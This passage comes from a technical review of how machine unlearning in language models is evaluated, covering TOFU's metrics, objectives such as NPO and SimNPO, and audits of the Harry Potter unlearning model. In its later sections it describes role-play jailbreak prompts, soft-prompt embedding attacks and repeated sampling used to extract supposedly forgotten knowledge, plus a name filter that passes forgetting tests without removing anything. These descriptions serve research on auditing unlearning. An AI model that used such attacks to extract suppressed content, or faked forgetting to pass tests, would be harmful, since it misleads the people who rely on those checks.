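Model utility is a harmonic mean, so a single low result reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. If eight of the numbers are 0.8 and the ninth is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.72 but the model utility is 0.30.

Even a good model's utility score is well below 1. The TOFU model in the example clearly gives the right genre a higher probability, but its truth ratio of 0.50 would contribute only 0.50 to the average. Model utility is therefore mostly useful for comparing models.

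### Forget quality

A single question isn't enough to tell whether a model has forgotten, so Maini and colleagues compute the truth ratio for every question in the forget set. They do this for both the unlearned model and the retain model, then compare the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

Let F_U(x) be the fraction of the unlearned model's ratios that are at most x, and F_R(x) the same for the retain model. The test finds the largest gap between the two curves:

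D = max over x of |F_U(x) − F_R(x)|

It then converts D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both collections came from the same distribution. This p-value is the forget quality. A value below 0.05, the usual threshold, means the test detected a difference between the unlearned model and the retain model. A high value means the test found no clear difference, but it doesn't show that there is none.

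Maini and colleagues tried the test on pairs of models for which they knew the right result. Retain models from different splits scored between 0.77 and 0.99 against each other on the forget sets. On authors that both models in a pair had studied, one comparison gave 0.9003. The TOFU model, which had forgotten nothing, scored about 10⁻¹⁹ against the retain model on the 10% split. (A figure caption in the paper puts this at 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ and an appendix table at 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹. The table gives the first number to a model with random weights, so the caption probably has the wrong one.)

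A low forget quality shows that a model differs from the retain model, but the difference need not be leftover knowledge. In the same table, the original Llama 2, which had never seen any of the invented authors, scored 0.0031 on the 10% split and 0.0297 on the 5% split, both failures. The retain model was trained on 180 or 190 other TOFU authors, which presumably taught it what such answers look like and so changed its truth ratios. The researchers also expected a model with random weights to score high on the forget set, since it knows nothing, but it got 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹. They nevertheless write that the tests confirmed all their expectations.

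The number of questions makes a huge difference as well. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives an approximation for a forget set of n questions:

p ≈ 2 · e^(−n·D²)

The formula gives these values:

| Split | Questions | p-value if D = 0.2 | Largest D that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.0007 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.10 |

A gap of 0.2 passes easily on the smallest split but fails badly on the largest. The TOFU model itself scored 0.0005 on the 1% split, a much milder failure than 10⁻¹⁹, even though by this formula its gap was wider there (roughly 0.45 against 0.33). *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) therefore describes forget quality as a measure of detectability rather than magnitude. *CLEAR* (2024), which adds pictures to a set of invented authors, replaced the p-value with a direct measure of the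 distance between the distributions because the p-value didn't consistently follow the differences between models.

A pass on the 1% split is weak evidence because the split has only 40 questions about two invented authors. None of the four methods in the TOFU paper scored above 0.01 on it with Llama 2. Within five months, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a method that scored 0.99 on the same released model, which is an impressive improvement on a small test.

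### What the researchers left out

Maini and colleagues acknowledge most of the benchmark's limits. It relies on fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and it only covers requests to forget everything about a person, not a single fact such as an address. TOFU also provides the exact forget set and retain set, which somebody handling a real request would have to find.

The TOFU paper also warns that a broken model can get a high forget quality. If the model produces gibberish, it may assign similarly low probabilities to right and wrong answers, and its truth ratios can then resemble those of the retain model. Such a model should have a very low utility, so the paper insists on reporting the two scores together. This exposes obviously broken models, but it doesn't detect a model that still works and has only learned to avoid the particular answers in the test.

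Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, give an example of how much the choice of answers matters. They used gradient ascent on the 1% split with Llama 3.1 8B. The logarithm of forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but the unlearned model still recited forgotten answers word for word, including that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When they replaced the paraphrases in the formula with the original answers, the result fell to −31.05. (They give these as base-10 logarithms, but 40 questions can't produce a p-value below about 10⁻²³, so the last figure at least needs some other explanation.)

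A score of −5.03 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001, which is still a clear failure, so Cho and colleagues go too far when they argue that the improvement suggests successful unlearning. The example does show that forget quality can improve greatly while the model still recites the answers.

### Paired questions and a name filter

In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that unlearning benchmarks are weak measures of progress. They looked at 72 papers from 2024 on language model unlearning and found that 31% used TOFU or WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Their main complaint is that the benchmarks always test forgotten and retained material in separate questions.

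One experiment combined two TOFU questions in a single prompt. The first was about Nikolai Abilov, whom the model was supposed to forget, and the second was about Adwoa Ampomah, whom it should still know. A retain model made up an answer to the first and got the second right. A model that had learned to say it didn't know refused to answer either. ECO, which first classifies the prompt as safe or forbidden, let both questions through and so revealed Abilov's name.

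Across many such pairs, both methods did much worse on questions about the retained authors than when those questions were asked alone. Gradient ascent did about as well either way, though its answers were worse to begin with. Thaker and colleagues name Llama-2-7b-chat as TOFU's model and used the TOFU group's default settings, so they presumably ran these tests on that model.

They also got the forgetting behavior TOFU tests for by using a filter, without removing anything from the model's weights. Nearly every question-and-answer pair contains the author's full name, so the filter looks for forgotten names and replaces the reply with an apology. It blocked every forget-set question on the two smaller splits and 99.7% on the largest, where one pair contained only a surname. It blocked no questions about the retained authors.

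The filter's results are weaker evidence against TOFU than they appear. The filter gives every answer containing a forgotten name a probability of zero, which leaves the truth ratio undefined, and Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed apology doesn't match what a retain model would output. The filter succeeds on a test that counts refusals, but TOFU doesn't define forgetting that way. The paired questions are a better objection, because ordinary users ask about two people at once and TOFU's scores are computed without such prompts.

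Even so, Thaker and colleagues want more research on data learned in fine-tuning, "in the vein of TOFU", because researchers can then train a retain model. They would add hidden test questions in other formats, and they want every paper to state what kind of attacker its method is meant to stop.

### Asking the same question a thousand times

Most chat programs choose tokens with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) sampled 1,024 answers to each question they tested instead of taking only the greedy one. Their TOFU experiments used Phi-1.5, not Llama 2.

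On a single TOFU question, unlearning methods that scored the same under greedy decoding had very different spreads of scores when answers were sampled. Across the dataset, the average sampled score for gradient ascent matched its greedy score, but individual answers varied widely. Greedy decoding thus estimated the average well but did not reveal the worst cases, which are what matter if the forgotten item is a password.

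The Llama 2 model that Scholten and colleagues studied was the WHP model. Its greedy answers to a set of Harry Potter questions suggested that no knowledge of the subject was left. Using sampled answers, they calculated an upper limit, at 99% confidence, on the chance that the next answer would contain the right keyword. This limit was above 10% for 38% of the questions. The actual chances would be somewhat lower, and a few of the correct keywords may be lucky guesses.

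Guessing becomes a serious problem when only the best of many answers counts. If each answer has a 1% chance of being right, the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts is 1 − 0.99^k, which is 47% for 64 attempts. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) scores a model by the most revealing of its k answers. In its tests on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B, leakage from models treated with existing unlearning methods rose steeply with k.

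Some rise is inevitable, however, because the best of 64 answers can't be worse on average than a single answer. In one example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, taken from the MUSE news data, the question is which number replaced 666 on a bus route to Hel in Poland. A model retrained without the article also produced the correct answer, 669, in 64 attempts. Results from repeated sampling therefore need to be compared with those of a retain model, as in any other test. Reisizadeh and colleagues also found that sampling mostly left the ranking of methods unchanged, so greedy scores may be adequate for choosing between methods even if they can't safely be used to conclude that a model has forgotten something.

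These findings are mainly a problem for ROUGE-L. Forget quality doesn't depend on greedy answers, because the truth ratio uses the model's probabilities directly, though only for six fixed answers per question.

### A test of the scores themselves

Three of TOFU's five authors later helped test whether such scores work. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 versions of Llama-3.2 1B on the facts in TOFU's 10% forget set, presented in various ways, and 30 on similar data without those facts. They then measured how well each of 12 scores separated the two groups, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

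The truth ratio came first with 0.95, compared with 0.82 for plain probability and 0.79 for ROUGE-L. This is good evidence that Maini and colleagues picked the right one of their three scores for testing forgetting. It isn't evidence for forget quality, which was not among the 12. However, in *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a similar study of a model that handles both images and text, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test separated such groups better than any of the other 12 scores.

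But none of the models in those two groups had gone through unlearning, and unlearning might make the truth ratio less useful by changing a model's answers without removing the facts. Dorna and colleagues checked this separately by taking unlearned models that had passed on a given score and training them on the forget set again. A score is rated 1 if it recovers no faster in these models than in a retain model trained on the material for the first time. The truth ratio was rated only 0.43, so many of the models that had passed on it relearned the facts suspiciously quickly. Dorna and colleagues recommended extraction strength instead, a score based on how much of an answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest.

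## The unlearning objectives tried on the Llama 2 TOFU model

Researchers who use TOFU start from the same kind of model and score results the same way, so the main thing they can change is the objective, the quantity that each training step tries to reduce. Maini and colleagues tried four simple objectives on the TOFU model. None worked, and much of the later work on the benchmark tries to fix what went wrong.

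In the formulas below, L_F is the average loss on the forget set and L_R is the average loss on the retain set. The loss on an answer is the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each correct token. The loss is zero if the model gives every correct token a probability of 1, and it has no upper limit.

### Four simple objectives

Gradient ascent reverses normal training by minimizing −L_F, the negative of the loss on the forget set. It had also done poorly at unlearning Harry Potter. The objective has no term to preserve the model's other knowledge, so the model typically ends up unable to write a sentence.

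Gradient difference adds some protection by minimizing L_R − L_F. To stay within TOFU's limit on computing time, the method draws one random retain question for every forget question. On the 1% split, each pass therefore uses 40 of the 3,960 retain questions. Its typical failure is instability. Maini and colleagues describe a zig-zag in which model utility drops sharply while forget quality improves, then gradually recovers while forget quality worsens.

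KL minimization also raises the loss on the forget set, but it protects the retain set differently. It compares the model's next-token probabilities with those of the TOFU model, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ_i p_i(old) · log( p_i(old) / p_i(new) )

The sum runs over the vocabulary and is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The objective is −L_F plus the average of this divergence over the retain text. KL minimization rewards the model for keeping all its old predictions, including its second and third choices, while gradient difference only rewards the right answer. The model still collapsed. When asked about the future of Raven Marais, one of the invented authors, a Llama 2 model trained this way for two passes began plausibly with a "Marais Marauders series" and then broke down into "running running running".

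The fourth objective replaces each answer to be forgotten with one of 100 refusals, such as "I do not know the answer", and minimizes L_R plus the loss on those refusals. Maini and colleagues call this preference optimization, although the formula contains no preferences. They also tried actual preference optimization, discussed below, and found it unstable. Neither term in the fourth objective rewards a high loss, so training doesn't push the model to write gibberish.

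The model learns to refuse instead, which makes it easy to tell apart from a retain model, since a retain model invents an answer when asked about an author it has never seen. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that models trained on refusals also tend to refuse commonsense questions.

### What happened to Llama 2

Maini and colleagues ran each method for five passes over the forget set, in batches of 32 questions, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻⁶ the weights hardly moved. On the 1% split, five passes over 40 questions come to about six updates. Model utility stayed roughly level on this split, but forget quality never rose above 0.01, so the test still easily distinguished every unlearned model from the retain model.

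On the 5% and 10% splits, the models that reached high forget quality were too damaged to use. Some began producing gibberish after two passes, on general knowledge as well as the invented authors, even when the method had access to the retain set.

Where the damage was milder, it was greatest on subjects close to the forget set. With gradient difference on the 5% split, ROUGE-L fell sharply on the other invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on world facts. Maini and colleagues remark that unlearning, unusually for machine learning, should overfit. The model has to change only its answers about one person, but training tends to generalize, so a model that unlearns invented biographies may also start making mistakes about Barack Obama.

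Zhang and colleagues repeated these baselines on Llama-2-7b-chat with ten passes instead of five. On the 1% split, some baselines got above 0.05, which seems to contradict the original paper, but the researchers checked the model after every update and plotted each method at its best point. Gradient ascent peaked at the sixth update and then deteriorated badly. Someone without a retain model would not know to keep the model from the sixth update.

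The two groups also disagree about the 5% split. Maini and colleagues report that several final models had high forget quality, and mention gradient ascent as an example of improvement. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, gradient ascent's forget quality, averaged over five random seeds, never reached 0.05. If a good score appears only briefly before the model collapses, small differences in the training schedule could affect whether researchers see it.

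### Why gradient ascent collapses

Gradient ascent lowers an answer's logit in steps proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the answer. The steps are small when the model is sure of the answer and grow as p falls. At p = 0.001, when the model has already stopped giving the answer, they are 99.9% of their maximum size.

The objective −L_F also has no lower bound, because it is the average of log p, which goes to minus infinity as p goes to zero. Lowering a token's probability from one in a million to one in a billion improves the objective exactly as much as lowering it from 100% to 0.1%, although only the second change would matter to a user. All these updates change weights that the model also uses for grammar and everything else it has learned.

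Adding the retain loss doesn't remove this problem, because L_R can't fall below zero while −L_F can fall without limit. Suppose that L_F rises from 5 to 10 and L_R rises from 0.1 to 2, which would mean severe damage to the model's performance on the retained authors. The gradient difference objective still improves, from −4.9 to −8. The KL penalty has the same weakness.

Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. The usual remedy is to stop early, but they found no clear pattern in when to stop.

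### Deriving NPO from preference optimization

Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), starts from a method for training chat models. In direct preference optimization (DPO), people compare two answers to the same prompt x, giving a winner y_w and a loser y_l. Let π_θ be the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy from before training. DPO minimizes

−(1/β) · log σ( β · log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

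where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and β is a positive constant. The loss falls when the winner becomes more probable than it was in the frozen copy, or when the loser becomes less probable.

An unlearning request supplies a loser, namely the answer to be forgotten, but no winner. Zhang and colleagues drop the winner's term and double the loss, which leaves

L_NPO = −(2/β) · log σ( −β · log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] )

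Writing r for the ratio π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) makes this easier to read. Since σ(−β log r) = 1/(1 + r^β), the loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

Unlearning starts with r at 1, and as the model forgets, r and the loss both fall toward 0. The loss can't go below 0, so making an improbable answer even less probable can't reduce it without limit.

Gradient ascent turns out to be a special case. When β is very small, r^β is approximately 1 + β log r, and log(2 + β log r) is approximately log 2 + (β/2) log r. Multiplying by 2/β gives

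L_NPO ≈ (2/β) log 2 + log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

Only the middle term depends on the weights being trained, and minimizing it is gradient ascent.

For larger β, the difference shows up in the gradient:

∇L_NPO = [2r^β / (1 + r^β)] · ∇log π_θ(y|x)

The part after the brackets is the gradient ascent update, and the brackets contain a weight that shrinks as the answer is forgotten. With β = 0.1, the weight starts at 1. It drops to 0.77 when the answer is a hundred times less probable than before, to 0.18 when it is ten billion times less probable, and to 0.02 when the ratio of new to old probability is 10⁻²⁰. The ratios are this small because they are for whole answers. In an answer of 60 tokens, a ratio of 10⁻¹⁰ only requires each token to fall to 68% of its old probability.

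Zhang and colleagues also prove a result about how fast the weights move away from their original values in logistic regression, a very simple classifier, when the examples to be forgotten have little in common. The distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Going from 10 steps to 1,000 would multiply the distance by 100 under gradient ascent and by roughly three under NPO.

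The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, but the Llama 2 experiments used AdamW, an optimizer that largely cancels changes in the overall size of the gradient, as Zhang and colleagues mention in another context. NPO's fading weight therefore probably helps mostly by changing how much each example contributes to an update. Answers the model has already forgotten count for less than those it still remembers, and less than the retain loss when there is one.

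### How NPO did on Llama 2

NPO was a big improvement. On the 1% split, three versions of it reached nearly perfect forget quality with competitive model utility. On the 5% split, only NPO methods had a forget quality above 0.05. On the 10% split, the version with a retain loss was the only method to exceed 0.05 while keeping most of the model's utility. Its forget quality also rose and then leveled off, so the choice of stopping point mattered much less.

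When asked about forgotten authors, these models wrote fluent sentences with the wrong facts, as a retain model would. Zhang and colleagues were surprised that the retain loss improved forget quality as well as utility, up to a weight of 2. They guess that the retain loss preserves the style of the answers while NPO removes the facts. This would explain the better forget quality, which measures similarity to a retain model, because the retain model has learned that style from the other authors.

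The researchers also tested much larger forget sets. NPO with a retain loss still passed when the model had to forget 20% or 30% of the authors. At 50% it scored around 0.001, but it passed after the researchers raised the weight of the retain loss to 5. With a weight of 12, it passed at 90%. Model utility stayed above 0.55 with both of these higher weights.

Zhang and colleagues' test did not become stricter as the forget set grew to 50% and 90%, because they still calculated truth ratios on at most 300 questions sampled from the 10% split. They also tuned the weights specifically for these larger tasks.

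### SimNPO: dropping the frozen copy

NPO measures progress against the model's starting point. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Simplicity Prevails* that this distributes unlearning poorly across answers. An answer's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so NPO unlearns long answers faster than short ones. On the 5% split, NPO's forget quality was 0.81 for the longer half of the answers and 0.58 for the shorter half. They also point out that r is 1 for every answer at the start, so NPO's first updates are practically gradient ascent.

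In another experiment, they trained Llama 2 on the retain set and only half of the 5% forget set, then unlearned both halves. NPO scored 0.47 on the half the model had never learned and 0.00 on the half it had. NPO passes comfortably when the model has learned the whole forget set, so the mixture seems to have caused the failure. Real forget sets may well be mixed like this, since a model memorizes some documents much better than others.

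Their method, SimNPO, removes the frozen copy and adjusts for length:

L_SimNPO = −(2/β) · log σ( −(β/|y|) · log π_θ(y|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. The constant γ can demand stronger forgetting, but zero worked best. With γ = 0, the loss becomes (2/β) · log(1 + q^β), where q = π_θ(y|x)^(1/|y|) is the same length-adjusted probability that TOFU uses as one of its scores. The gradient weight is now

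[2q^β / (1 + q^β)] · (1/|y|)

For β = 2.5, the part in brackets is 0.99 when q is 0.99, 0.30 when q is 0.5, and 0.006 when q is 0.1. SimNPO's updates therefore get smaller as the answer becomes less probable, regardless of how probable it was before. In the test with the half-learned forget set, SimNPO scored 0.70 on both halves.

Fan and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-2-7b-chat. The TOFU model's utility before unlearning was 0.62.

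| Method | Forget quality, 5% split | Model utility, 5% split | Forget quality, 10% split | Model utility, 10% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.56 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.54 |
| "I do not know" training | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.57 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.54 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| SimNPO with retain loss | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

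The gap between the first three methods and the last two is very large. SimNPO's lead over NPO is much less certain, because once a p-value is well above 0.05, a higher one is only weak evidence of a closer match. Fan and colleagues also searched for good settings for NPO and SimNPO but ran the older methods with settings from earlier papers.

Model utility also hides serious damage in this table. On the 5% split, NPO's ROUGE-L score for the authors it was supposed to keep fell from 0.98 to 0.47, and SimNPO's fell to 0.54. The original Llama 2 chat model, which had not been trained on the TOFU authors, scored 0.36 on a sample of these questions. By this measure, both methods lost most of what the model had learned about the retained authors. Overall utility barely moved, at 0.57 against an original 0.62, because it averages nine numbers, and several of the ones for real authors and world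 facts rose.

A deeper problem with NPO and SimNPO is that both are minimized by a model that gives the forgotten answer a probability of zero, while a retain model still gives "Historical Fiction" a fair chance of being an invented author's genre. Both objectives score well because training slows down near the retain model's probability, and their settings determine where the slowdown happens.

Another approach keeps the forgetting objective but restricts how the weights may change. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) does this with a null-space projection, tested on the same Llama 2 model. A layer with weight matrix W takes a hidden state h and computes Wh. An update ΔW with ΔWh = 0 leaves that output unchanged, so a projection that keeps only such updates can preserve the layer's outputs on chosen inputs. The paper reports higher forget quality than competing methods on the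 1% and 5% splits, along with much lower ROUGE-L on the forget set.

### TOFU scores in 2025 and 2026

Most TOFU experiments now use models other than Llama 2. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) attributes the wider choice of models to OpenUnlearning, the software that Dorna and colleagues released in 2025. *Cascade* (2026), for instance, uses Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and two small Qwen3 models. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) still tests Llama 2, alongside Qwen3-8B.

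The scores have changed too, and researchers don't agree on how to combine them. Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on the 10% split with Llama 3.2 1B, giving each method 27 tuning trials. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of three parts: how little of the forgotten material the model retains, how well it keeps its other abilities, and privacy. They measure privacy with membership inference attacks, which use a model's probabilities to guess whether it was trained on a particular text. A model that assigns an unusually low probability to the forgotten text scores badly on privacy.

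Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, used the same split and the same size of Llama 3.2. Their score is the harmonic mean of model utility, 1 − P and 1 − ROUGE-L, where P is the average probability of the forgotten answers. The two scores agree fairly well on RMU but disagree sharply on SimNPO and gradient difference:

| Model | Dorna and colleagues | Toufikuzzaman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
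| Retain model | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| SimNPO | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| RMU | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| NPO | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Gradient difference | 0.009 | 0.62 |

(RMU pushes the model's hidden states for forgotten text toward random values.)

Part of the disagreement comes from the training settings. In the second comparison, the SimNPO model still gave the answers it was meant to forget an average probability of 0.84, so it had hardly unlearned anything. Gradient difference, by contrast, forgets too much, making the answers far less probable than a retain model would. The first score penalizes this and the second rewards it, so the method does terribly in one column and well in the other. Dorna and colleagues warn that combining their own numbers in other ways also changes the ranking.

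BLADE, the method that Toufikuzzaman and colleagues propose, scores 0.80 on their measure, well above the retain model. It changes the forgetting objective to

average over tokens of max(0, τ · log V − H)

where V is the size of the vocabulary, τ is a fraction between 0 and 1, and H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a measure of how uncertain it is. Once the model is uncertain enough about a token, the loss and its gradient are exactly zero. NPO's gradient only fades, so this is a cleaner stopping rule. The method also repairs damage on the retain set before each forgetting step, and model utility stayed at 0.59, the same as the retain model's.

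BLADE's ROUGE-L score on the forget set was 0.04, compared with 0.38 for the retain model. A model that had never seen the authors in the forget set would still repeat the author's name and use many of the same ordinary words as the reference answer, so an answer with almost no words in common is a sign that somebody has tampered with the model. By TOFU's original definition of forgetting, scoring below the retain model is a failure. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also acknowledge that further training on the forget set weakens BLADE's results.

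A model that passes TOFU's tests may still contain the information it was meant to forget. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 398 unlearned models, published by Dorna and colleagues, questions that pointed to a forgotten author without giving the name. They counted only the questions where the model didn't produce the name. They then translated the hidden states from the middle and later layers into predicted words and checked whether any part of the name was among the top ten.

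In 85% of the 398 models, including many that had passed the usual tests of forgetting and utility, the name turned up more often than in the retain model. The models cover a wide range of settings, some of them poor, so 85% isn't the failure rate for carefully tuned unlearning.

On a scale where 0 is the retain model's level and 1 is the level before unlearning, the median NPO model scored 0.00. The median was 0.62 for SimNPO, which had beaten NPO on both of TOFU's scores with Llama 2. For models trained with ordinary fine-tuning to say "I do not know", the median was 1.00, so the typical model had the name as readily available inside it as before unlearning.

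## What questions and prompts drew from the unlearned Harry Potter model

The first outside audit of the WHP model appeared in October 2023, the same month as the model. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) developed a method for guessing whether a text was in a model's training data. They used it to look for parts of the Harry Potter books that unlearning had barely affected, then tested the WHP model on those parts.

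### Finding the passages that changed least

They call their score Min-K%. The idea is that a text the model has never seen usually contains a few words to which the model gives a very low probability, while a text from its training data contains fewer. The score is the average log-probability of the least likely k% of the tokens:

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) · Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

The sum runs over those unlikely tokens only, and E is the number of them. Shi and colleagues used k = 20.

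The audit scored each passage with both the original Llama 2 chat model and the WHP model. It flagged a passage as a possible unlearning failure if the ratio of the two scores was between 1/1.15 and 1.15.

For a ten-token sentence, the score covers the two least likely tokens. If the original model assigns them probabilities of 1% and 5%, its score is −3.80. If the WHP model assigns them 0.5% and 5%, its score is −4.15 and the ratio is 1.09, so the sentence is suspicious. If unlearning had cut the probabilities to 0.01% and 1%, the score would be −6.91 and the ratio 1.82, and the sentence would not be suspicious.

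The first four books yielded about 1,000 passages of 512 words, and 188 of them were suspicious. Perplexity, a more common score based on all the tokens, flagged none. The comparison may be unfair because the usual formula for perplexity is exponential, so a 15% limit allows a much smaller change in the underlying log-probabilities.

Shi and colleagues then gave the WHP model the first 200 words of each suspicious passage and sampled 20 continuations. GPT-4 rated each one's similarity to the real story from 1 to 5. They report that 5.3% of the continuations scored 4 or more and that 10 passages reached this level. The percentage probably refers to passages, since 10 out of 188 is 5.3%. It's unclear how they combined the 20 continuations of each passage.

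Ten passages out of a thousand isn't many, but the researchers didn't test the passages their filter had cleared. They also didn't give the same openings to a model that hadn't been trained on the books. Some of the similarity may come from the openings themselves, since two hundred words of a scene reveal a lot about what happens next. A ratio near 1 can also mean that Llama 2 never learned the passage well, so there was little to unlearn.

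The second half of the audit is more convincing. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 questions about Harry Potter, and the same filter flagged 103 of them. The WHP model answered each question 20 times. Its average ROUGE-L score was 0.23 on the flagged questions and 0.10 on the others, so the filter did find questions on which the model had retained more knowledge of Harry Potter.

The WHP model answered some questions correctly. It gave Aragog as the name of Hagrid's giant spider friend and "Accio" as the spell that summons objects. In other cases it attributed correct facts to books that don't exist. It answered that a dragon guards the vaults at Gringotts, but placed them in "the Harry Roper series by T.L. Knighton". It described "Alohomora" as a spell that unlocks doors, but credited it to a "Magic for Good" series by John G. Hartness.

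Eldan and Russinovich wanted to break the links between things in the Harry Potter world. In the Gringotts answer, the link between the bank and the dragon survived and only the title changed. Their own example of Hogwarts in a "Harry Hex" series follows the same pattern.

Some of the published answers are better evidence than others, however. One question asked which magical creature guards treasure, and almost any language model would answer "a dragon", whereas a model would be unlikely to guess "Aragog" without knowing the books.

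### Prompts that raised the Familiarity score

In February 2024, Lynch and colleagues published a broader set of tests of the released model. They began with Familiarity, on which the WHP model scored 0.09. This was 77% below Llama 2's score, which implies that Llama 2 scored about 0.39. Eldan and Russinovich had reported a 98% fall, from 0.290 to 0.007.

Both models thus scored roughly 0.1 higher than in the original paper, as expected if the grader gives credit too freely. To and Le (2025), in *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, found signs of this problem when they used the original grading instructions with GPT-4o mini on 50 questions. Only 28% of the answers it marked as containing Harry Potter references actually did. GPT-4o mini is a weaker grader than GPT-4, so the problem may have been smaller in the earlier tests. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning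 in LLMs*, also suggest that the two groups' numbers differ because they used slightly different grading models.

Lynch and colleagues then had GPT-4 translate the prompts into Spanish and Russian, because fine-tuning in English doesn't always carry over to other languages. Familiarity dropped a lot for both models, and the WHP model stayed below Llama 2. Llama 2 did so poorly in these languages that there was little to compare, but the result slightly favors the unlearning method.

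The next test used two role-play prompts modeled on jailbreaks that had worked against Llama 2. They modestly raised the WHP model's Familiarity and narrowed the gap between the models.

Adding background about the series had a similar effect. The researchers put the first few lines of the first book or a summary of the series before each prompt. They tried to keep the answers to the test prompts out of the summaries, so that any new details would have to come from the model.

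It is hard to be sure that the prompts drew out knowledge the model had retained after unlearning. The summaries in them mention Voldemort, Dumbledore and Hogwarts, and a model that had never been trained on text about Harry Potter could copy those names into its completion. The experiment didn't include such a model for comparison, so it can't show how much of the increase came from copying.

The WHP model scored lower than Llama 2 on Familiarity in all of these tests, even after the researchers fine-tuned both models on excerpts from the books. This is good evidence for part of the original claim. The method made Llama 2 much less likely to mention Harry Potter details when continuing a story, even with prompts unlike those in its training.

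### The case against Familiarity

Lynch and colleagues doubted that Familiarity was the right thing to measure, because a model can lower its score just by avoiding the books' vocabulary, as the method trained it to do. A model could retain the fact that Dumbledore runs Hogwarts and still score zero by not writing his name.

The researchers used GPT-4 to help write 1,239 trivia questions. In one version, the model chooses between a right and a wrong answer by replying A or B, so it can answer without using any vocabulary from the books. The wrong answers come in an easy set and a hard set, and the hard ones are plausible answers from within the Harry Potter world. In another version, the model writes a short answer and GPT-4 grades it.

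Most of the gap between the two models disappeared on the A-or-B questions. On the short-answer questions, the WHP model did better than Llama 2. Unlearning can hardly have added to its knowledge of Harry Potter, so the difference probably comes from how the two models phrase their answers or from GPT-4's marking.

The short-answer result also counts against the vocabulary argument. Short answers to trivia questions are full of names, so a model that had only learned to avoid those names should have done badly. The form of the prompt may matter more than its vocabulary. The unlearning data was mostly prose from the novels, and Lynch and colleagues point out that answering questions is a different task from the story-writing that the method directly changed.

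Another test from the same month seems to contradict theirs. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) asked the released model 55 Harry Potter questions and searched the replies for the right keyword. Llama 2 got 19 right (34.5%) and the WHP model only 2 (3.6%), so unlearning appeared to have worked very well on these questions.

But when Schwinn and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question with a lot of randomness, the right keyword appeared at least once for 27.8% of the questions. This isn't directly comparable with Llama 2's 34.5%, which came from one answer per question, and with 100 answers some keywords could appear by chance. Even so, the model could probably still produce most of the answers that seemed to be gone.

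The researchers also attacked the numerical vectors that represent the input, which requires access to the model's weights. This raised the share of correct answers to as much as 30.9%.

It is debatable how much that last figure proves. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* that attacks of this type can make a model output practically anything, even random strings of more than 400 characters that no model could have memorized. An attack that strong can supply an answer itself instead of extracting it from the model.

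The objection is weaker against the Harry Potter result than it first appears. Chen and colleagues aimed their attack at the exact text they wanted, but Schwinn and colleagues aimed theirs at a cooperative opening to the reply that didn't contain the answer, so the model had to supply the answer itself.

### Damage to related subjects

Lynch and colleagues also looked for side effects on subjects closer to the forget set than the original paper's general benchmarks. They made 45 to 50 prompts on each of five subjects: English mythology, Dungeons & Dragons, *The Lord of the Rings*, *The Wizard of Oz* and the production of the Harry Potter films. The WHP model scored lower on Familiarity than Llama 2 on four of the five.

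The unlearned model did significantly worse on film production and English mythology. The decline on film production might be acceptable, since the Microsoft researchers never quite settled whether they wanted to erase everything about Harry Potter or just the books. The decline on English mythology is harder to justify, because J.K. Rowling didn't create King Arthur, and someone who had asked a company to remove her novels would have no reason to want him removed too.

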